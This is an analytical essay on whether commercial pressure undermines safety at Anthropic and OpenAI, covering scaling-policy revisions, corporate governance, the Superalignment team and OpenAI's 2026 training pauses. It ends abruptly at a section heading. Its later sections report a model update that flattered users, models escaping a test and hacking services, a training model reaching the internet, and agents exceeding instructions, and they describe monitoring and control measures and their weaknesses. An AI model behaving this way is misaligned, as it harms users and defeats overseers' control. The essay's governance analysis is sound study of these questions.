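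Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the company stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which Anthropic (2026) described as a clarification. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*'s appendix on competitors, Anthropic now states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the table does not cover. This wording favors pausing more than version 3.0 did, but Anthropic still does not promise to pause.

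Version 3.4 also narrowed two provisions. Anthropic now has to share its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular security clearance. It also clarified that AI tools would not cross its threshold for accelerating AI research if they were only keeping progress steady as other sources of progress slowed. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. A company trying to avoid the consequences of a threshold might also redefine it as it got close. But Anthropic still told investors in November that it might be about to meet the threshold, so the new definition has not made the threshold impossible to meet.

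### Commercial pressure or sound judgement

The race model offers a rough check on Anthropic's claim that pausing alone can make the world less safe. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a team that drops out, but their reasoning extends to one. Take the leader with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and therefore a safety level of 0.4. If it drops out and only one rival is left, that rival has nobody to outrun and can choose complete safety, so the pause makes the world much safer. But suppose there is a third team, only 0.05 behind the second. Those two now race each other, and safety falls to

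0.05/0.5 = 0.1

A pause by the leader does harm in this example because the remaining teams are closer to each other than the second was to the leader. If the third team were 0.3 behind, safety would rise to 0.6. Anthropic has several strong rivals, so its worry is reasonable. The calculation leaves out the chance that a pause would persuade governments or other developers to act, and the possibility that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals would be in the same position.

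Even if Anthropic's judgement is right, commercial pressure may still partly explain the policy change. A developer funded entirely by donations could make the same argument about careless rivals. But Anthropic would lose its position if it paused, largely because its customers can leave at short notice while its compute bills continue. The company also closed a funding round in the month it changed the policy, though this is weak evidence of a connection because it has raised money so often.

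Fear of falling behind doesn't explain why Anthropic would avoid promises that would barely slow it down. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Version 3.0 has no such commitments, which suggests that Anthropic also had other reasons for wanting to keep its freedom.

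Anthropic's lobbying is another test of whether it sincerely believes it cannot be careful alone, because a company that believes this should want laws that make everyone careful, even if they cost it money. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts lagged behind what its own argument required. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that by the end of November, Dario Amodei was urging the federal government to provide for pauses in AI training.

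Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic would hold back its next model for six weeks to develop better protections, and for longer if it was not satisfied by January. The decision did not depend on any rival agreeing first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in releases, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

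The delay is evidence against the claim that competition leaves a company no choice, but it is fairly short, and Anthropic could afford it. A stronger test would be a delay that lasted until rivals had visibly better models and customers had begun to leave. If Anthropic still waited, commercial pressure would look like a poor explanation for its change of policy. If it ended the delay because rivals were ahead and customers were leaving, commercial pressure would remain a possible explanation, but so would Anthropic's theory about careless rivals, which also predicts that it would resume. Outsiders would then need to see whether the internal discussion was about risk to the world or about revenue.

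### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also raise standards. If one developer adopts a precaution and shows it is affordable, customers, employees and governments can ask the others why they have not done the same. The company hoped its scaling policy would start such a "race to the top".

There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety policy encouraged other companies to adopt their own. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that some companies later introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks for managing catastrophic risk since 2023. They also note that these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

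It is harder to tell how much of this was due to competition. Governments were also pressing for such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they got 16 companies to promise to publish them. Publishing a framework also takes little effort. The filters are better evidence because they take effort to build and sometimes block legitimate questions, but Anthropic itself describes their cost as reasonable. Its new promise to match a rival's better precaution applies only if the cost is similar or lower. A race to the top seems to work best for precautions that are visible and not very expensive. That excludes much exploratory research on deceptive models, which outsiders rarely see and which may produce nothing a rival could copy for years.

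Companies can also copy one another's weaker standards. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund worry that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its risk reports. Participants in the race experiment similarly tended to copy their rival's choice, whichever it was.

### Agreeing to slow down

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. Similarly, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a careful project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A company that kept this promise would have an enmity near zero towards such a rival. But it would have to give up its investors' hopes of winning, and it could always doubt that the rival was careful enough.

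Developers could instead agree on limits while remaining competitors. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers would raise over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond a limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI had paused some of its own training earlier that year.

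A limit of this kind needs a measure that every developer accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and has fallen steadily as models have improved.

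Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to complete tasks by trial and error. This can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so developers could obey the limit and keep racing.

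The exchange is encouraging because two close rivals are discussing how to restrain themselves and one has released data to help, but it has not yet produced an agreement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only with the rest of the industry, and OpenAI also proposes joint action. Each company may sincerely prefer a slower race and still wait for the other. The six-week delay goes a little further, because Anthropic started it alone.

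Anthropic is also seeking government action. In its October roadmap, it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

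Competition law is one reason companies may need a government's help. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. European law contains a similar ban. If the largest developers agreed to hold back their best models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a regulator could suspect that the companies were also protecting their profits.

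Good intentions are not a sufficient defence for companies that agree not to compete. In 1978 a society of American engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because companies cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Courts and regulators also have good reason to be suspicious of agreements about safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

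Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Developers can share methods for testing whether a model is deceptive without agreeing on what to sell or when. A company can also decide on its own to match precautions that its rivals have published, as Anthropic's appendix provides. An agreement on when to release models or how capable they may be is much closer to what the law forbids. Congress could exempt such agreements, or make them unnecessary by imposing the limits itself. American developers would still have to compete with foreign ones beyond the reach of American law.

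## Whether a company's legal structure can protect its purpose

The fourth premise of the argument is that no internal safeguard reliably overrides commercial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI both run their businesses as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Each also lets a separate body choose directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation. The premise is false if either arrangement reliably overrides commercial pressure when safety is expensive.

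### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. The law does not rank or weight these three, so a director can nearly always favour profit, or nearly always favour safety, and still claim to have struck a balance.

Public benefit corporation status gives directors the most additional freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may take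 the buyer's character into account. The status matters less for everyday decisions, because courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide discretion, and those directors can usually defend a delay as good for long-term profits.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, and many employees probably own that many. But someone harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground, because directors owe no duty to people merely for having an interest in the public benefit.

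A shareholder who does sue has to show more than a poor decision. Directors meet their duty if they are informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve their decision. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a director with $20 billion of stock can vote to release a model and still be "disinterested". If the directors read one expert report in favour of releasing a model and another in favour of waiting, a court would probably uphold either choice. The law therefore protects directors who want to be careful, but does little to make other directors careful.

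A company can also give up the status. The directors must approve the change first, and since 2020 it has then needed only an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes, unless the charter requires more.

There is little experience of how the duty works when pursuing the public benefit costs billions. ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems as listed public benefit corporations, and all are far smaller than Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. Any such discount did not stop the company from raising $81.3 billion.

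### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The duty to balance leaves the decision to the directors, so it matters who chooses them. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of shares, which separate ownership of the company from control over it.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
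| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders' share decides the election of the other three and most other shareholder votes. Anthropic warns members of the public who buy Class A shares that they therefore cannot elect any directors, "regardless of how they vote".

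The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. Together they therefore own about a tenth of it. If they each give away 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Selling new shares to the public does not reduce their percentage of the vote either.

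Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' vote. If no four agree, the founders' share follows the split among Class A votes, so public investors have real influence only when the founders are divided.

Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at their company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This slows down a hostile takeover because, even if the trust had also lost its power by then, a buyer would need two rounds of elections to replace a majority of the seven directors.

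### What the trustees can do

The trust's share has no expiry date. Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

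News reports differ on how much power the trustees have. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly rules out any trustee authority over daily management and strategy. The trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

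The trust has a veto in one situation. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, both the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely on the grounds that it adds little to the risks other developers already create. This is the argument a company in a race is most likely to use. But the veto comes from a policy that Anthropic has revised several times, so it is less secure than the trust's right to elect directors.

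NPR reports that the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven of them consent and the proposal wins a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' own 50.1 percent counts towards that majority, they could dissolve the trust on their own. However, both Mowshowitz and Roberto Tallarita describe the danger as an alliance between founders and employees, which suggests that employees also have a say. Tallarita gives the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests.

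Outside shareholders can hardly enforce the trust's terms. Sharma found that they must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year before they sue, and keep holding them throughout the case. If all the relevant shares made up half of a company worth $1.3 trillion, a 10 percent stake in them would cost $65 billion. Nobody who first bought shares at the listing could sue before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but an outsider who thinks they are all failing to do so has no practical remedy.

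### A six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that customers want to buy, but the four directors the trust elected outvote the three the founders elected and hold it back for six months of further testing. If each month costs $0.56 billion, as in the earlier illustration, the delay costs about $3.4 billion, or less than 3 percent of the cash Anthropic held before its listing.

The chief executive might try to release the model anyway. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the company has assessed the risks properly and has an adequate plan for release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, says in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that he has seen no explicit requirement for them to defer to the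 board on such decisions. The directors would therefore have to step in on their own initiative. Delaware law entitles them to do so because it puts a company's management under its board, and they can dismiss an executive who defies them.

Public shareholders could not stop the delay, because they would lose any vote and a lawsuit would almost certainly fail. Waiting for test results is a decision a reasonable person could approve. Amazon and Google could not use their Class N shares to vote against it. All of these investors could sell their shares, but that would not require anyone to release the model.

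The founders could outvote everyone else on general matters, but they could not vote out the trust's directors. They would have to persuade the trustees to dismiss them or dissolve the trust, which would require every founder to agree. So the delay would probably last as long as the trustees kept supporting the four directors who voted for it.

The outcome could have been different a few weeks before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October because a director had resigned in May. The same disagreement would then have produced a three-three tie, and the charter in force at the time would have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote. The trustees had the right to appoint a majority of the board but had not fully used it.

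Now suppose the directors want to release the model at once and someone else wants them to wait. The trustees could withhold approval if the case for release relied heavily on what other developers were doing. Otherwise they could replace their four directors, but they might learn of the problem too late, and the new directors could reach the same decision. A shareholder could sue, but the same lenient legal test that protects a delay would protect the release. The company's structure would give people at risk from the model no way to act.

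### Trusting the founders

Critics regard Anthropic's trust as a weak safeguard for decisions that might affect everyone. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told The Verge that he does not have "strong hopes" for the trust as a means of governing the company, because it has no authority over day-to-day decisions. A former employee doubted that it had any meaningful power. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that the trust and the founders hold the real power, so people have to decide whether they believe both will weigh society's interests properly. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes all three.

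The trustees' independence is also open to question. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' careers in global health, national security, economics and physics support this view. They may be good at recognising a dishonest executive, but they would need expert advice to judge a test for hidden goals.

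The board has a similar problem. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to run the committee that nominates board members, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board's seats. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. A separate safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, but both depend heavily on its staff for information about its models.

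Anthropic's defenders can reply that the structure was built to keep ordinary shareholders from forcing a launch, and it does this very well. A hedge fund that bought every share on the market would still not control the board. While its founders and trustees remain united, Anthropic has almost no reason for the fear of a takeover that Hart and Zingales blame for amoral drift.

Both sides are largely right about what the structure does. It shifts decisions from investors who mostly want returns to people who have said for years that they worry about catastrophe. This should help safety if the founders and trustees mean what they say and have good judgement. But the founders also own more of the company than most investors do, and nobody outside the company can remove them if they change their minds.

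### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI first tried to limit the influence of profit by capping investors' returns. In 2019 it set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI also warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

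The cap on returns determined who would benefit if the company became extremely successful, but it probably had little effect on everyday decisions. Until an investment had grown a hundredfold, the investor gained from each additional dollar of profit, as in any other company. Investors had no reason to favour extra risks for a 200-fold return, but they had the usual reasons to want the next product on sale quickly.

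The nonprofit's control was the more important safeguard. Its board could dismiss the chief executive, and its members did not answer to investors.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. OpenAI brought him back four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

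The directors kept all of their legal powers until they agreed to a settlement, and no court or shareholder vote overruled them. But if the staff who had built the company's valuable models had left for Microsoft, the board would have controlled those models with hardly anyone to run or improve them.

Money probably strengthened the revolt. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. They may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a board that had given almost no explanation. The threat to resign doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

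The 2023 episode does not clearly show whether a board can put safety ahead of profit, though it is often treated as proof that one cannot. An independent review found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. They also acted without warning, whereas a board that wants six more months of testing can explain its reasons to staff first. The episode shows that a board needs the cooperation of the people it governs, but not how many of them would refuse to cooperate over a well-explained safety decision.

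Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt if their directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei. The company's employees can now sell shares on a public market, so those who leave have less reason to worry about whether a private sale will go ahead. But a rival would find it harder to hire 5,300 people than 770, and employees who joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety might support the trustees.

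### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns because it needed money. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In May, Altman told employees that a cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful ones. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October and gave its investors ordinary shares with no limit on their value.

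OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to object to its restructuring. In the final arrangement, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owned 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation. Stokel-Walker describes two of the conditions agreed with California. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

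Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a condition for OpenAI that goes further than the law on public benefit corporations. On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors only have to weigh those interests against others. Public officials also oversee OpenAI's foundation and can act without owning shares, whereas Anthropic has no charity at the top of its structure for them to supervise.

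The weakness is that largely the same people sit on the foundation's board and the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants, but she also remarks that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors partly offset the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not sit on the commercial board. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback who became a director in September 2026, attends it as a non-voting observer.

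Altman or someone he designates still normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. The committee has to know enough about a model to object in time. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it does because, as Aprill points out, companies like OpenAI have to disclose very little about how they govern themselves.

### Pressures a structure can block

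A well-designed legal structure can stop shareholders from voting for a launch, defeat most lawsuits over lost profit and keep out a hostile buyer. Anthropic's does all three. Without these protections, a fund that disliked the six-month delay could campaign to replace the directors who voted for it.

A legal structure protects a company's purpose less well when the company needs new capital, because investors can refuse to provide it unless the structure changes. SoftBank helped end OpenAI's profit cap without a majority of votes, by making part of its investment conditional on the change. Anthropic's founders and trustees could reject similar terms, but if the company were short of cash, they would have to choose between weakening the structure and cutting its research.

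A company's legal structure cannot make employees stay, but their freedom to leave does not always favour profit. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in support of a chief executive whom investors also wanted back, but seven people had earlier left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic. A board may lose people who want to build quickly if it delays a model, or safety researchers if it releases one too soon.

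A company's legal structure does not protect it from competition. If a rival released a better model in the second month of Anthropic's delay, customers could switch the same day. The trust could keep the directors in their jobs, but Anthropic would still lose the revenue from those customers.

The fourth premise is therefore right that no structure reliably overrides commercial pressure, but wrong if it means that structures make no difference. They give directors who want to be careful more freedom to do so, and how much more depends on the company's finances. Sharma recommends that before approving a launch, a board ask the chief financial officer how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and staff pay. Anthropic could afford such a delay today. But if no revenue came in, its contracts would use up the cash it held before the listing in about 15 months. If sales fell far short of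 what it owed under those contracts, the trustees could still elect four directors, but the company might not be able to afford a delay.

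## What companies did when safety cost them money

Directors who are free to delay a profitable model may still release it. Whether the pursuit of returns crowds out long-term safety work therefore depends on what companies did when safety and revenue conflicted.

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced several decisions since 2023 in which safety could cost them money. Understanding each one requires knowing what was at stake, who decided, what the company gave up and what else could explain the choice. Most of the evidence comes from former staff or the companies themselves, and the companies rarely publish what a decision cost.

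### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. Such systems did not exist and no customer was asking for the research, so it was a clear example of long-term safety work. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

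The company disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to its promised share. It received far less in OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed quarterly, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

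In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. How far this fell short depends on what the promise meant, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained that to the team. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

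Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the promise and, based on Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold annual increase, about 200 by early 2024. The team's share of 1 to 2 percent would then be 2 to 4 units, compared with 20 under the most generous reading of the promise and 5 under the second. That share fits only the third reading, and OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year.

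The sources disagree about what caused the shortage. Five of them said it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Sutskever then stopped taking part in the team's work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to secure chips. On this account, internal politics was largely to blame. Another source said the team had struggled for compute from the beginning, which fits a steadier cause such as commercial demand. The promise may also have been less firm than it sounded. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which staff accused Altman of repeated deception. If the accusations are fair, the broken promise may have had as much to do with his conduct as with investors.

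When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and, according to Kahn, replied that the company's safety efforts had to keep pace with the stakes as its models advanced. They planned to emphasise testing models under development over theoretical work on making future ones safe. There is a good scientific case for this, because real models often behave in ways theorists did not expect. But it also moves effort towards models that will soon be on sale, as one would expect from a company under commercial pressure.

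OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people, within the company. Leike went to Anthropic and continued similar research there. At least six other safety researchers had also left OpenAI in recent months. Many people who left had a financial reason not to criticise the company, because OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they did. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

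The Superalignment case is strong evidence of crowding out because OpenAI fell so far short of its own promise. The chips it refused the team probably went to training new models or serving customers, but nobody has published the allocation.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models for dangerous capabilities from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released a few days after the report. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure.

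OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could explain much of the change. But faster tests help less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months.

GPT-4 is also an imperfect comparison because OpenAI finished training it before ChatGPT launched, when the company had few customers waiting and no close rival. Testing time therefore shrank while competition grew, which is what the critics' argument predicts. But releases also became more frequent, with less change between them, and smaller changes may need less testing. OpenAI has not published what a longer wait would have cost it.

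Much of this testing concerned misuse of current models, so the report is better evidence of pressure on safety work in general than of a cut in long-term research.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

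OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the ratings that steer the model's training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes weakened the rating that had kept flattery in check.

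The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not check for flattery, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

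Waiting would probably have cost OpenAI little, because this was one of a series of routine updates. OpenAI's account does not mention revenue or competitors, and any organisation might trust figures over a few experts' unease. But the figures measured how much people liked the product, and liking it also keeps them subscribing. A company with plenty of data on customers' approval and none on whether flattery harms them can make a commercially biased decision without anyone thinking about money.

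This was mainly a failure of product safety, and OpenAI corrected it within days because the problem was visible. According to the same account, OpenAI was working on better tests for less visible risks such as deception, but had mostly used such tests to track general progress rather than to block launches. After the episode, it promised to let problems such as deception stop a release even when user data looked good.

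### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different model that was still unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned such run remained on hold while it tested smaller ones for signs of misbehaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the pause did not cover all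 research and training, or any products already available to customers.

OpenAI had already set the relevant rule in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires adequate safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical level, even during development. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, as they do for releases, so the people who chose to pause were largely those responsible for the company's commercial success.

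The second pause came after a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

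Training resumed on 1 October, so this pause lasted at most eleven days. Two weeks earlier, Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, but OpenAI paused after the incident without waiting for them.

### What the pauses cost and changed

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has published no figure. Experts told Fortune the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the pause itself, which could have cost far more. If OpenAI spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, about as much as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and a two-week pause leaves a fifth of that compute idle, the waste would be about $300 million. The real loss would be smaller if OpenAI found other uses for the chips, and larger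 if it lost customers because of the delay.

OpenAI did not obviously lose many customers by pausing some of its training. It had launched Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the first pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of chips also loses less by pausing some training, because it can use those chips to serve customers, though OpenAI has not said that it did so. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company does describe the September pause as a competitive disadvantage.

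The safeguards that followed may cost more than the pauses. OpenAI now uses AI systems to watch for dangerous behaviour whenever a sufficiently capable model uses tools in training or evaluation. It estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the monitored models' computing use. In August the company required its safety, security and research teams to halt an activity if they could not rule out a serious threat within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a later, central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

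OpenAI also barred its frontier training from the live internet and set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found flaws that the company then fixed, and another in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

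The most ambitious change concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". When an argument is written down, events can show which step was wrong. OpenAI's earlier safety case had assumed that the model in the September incident could not reach the internet, so the company knew which assumption had failed.

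### Why OpenAI paused

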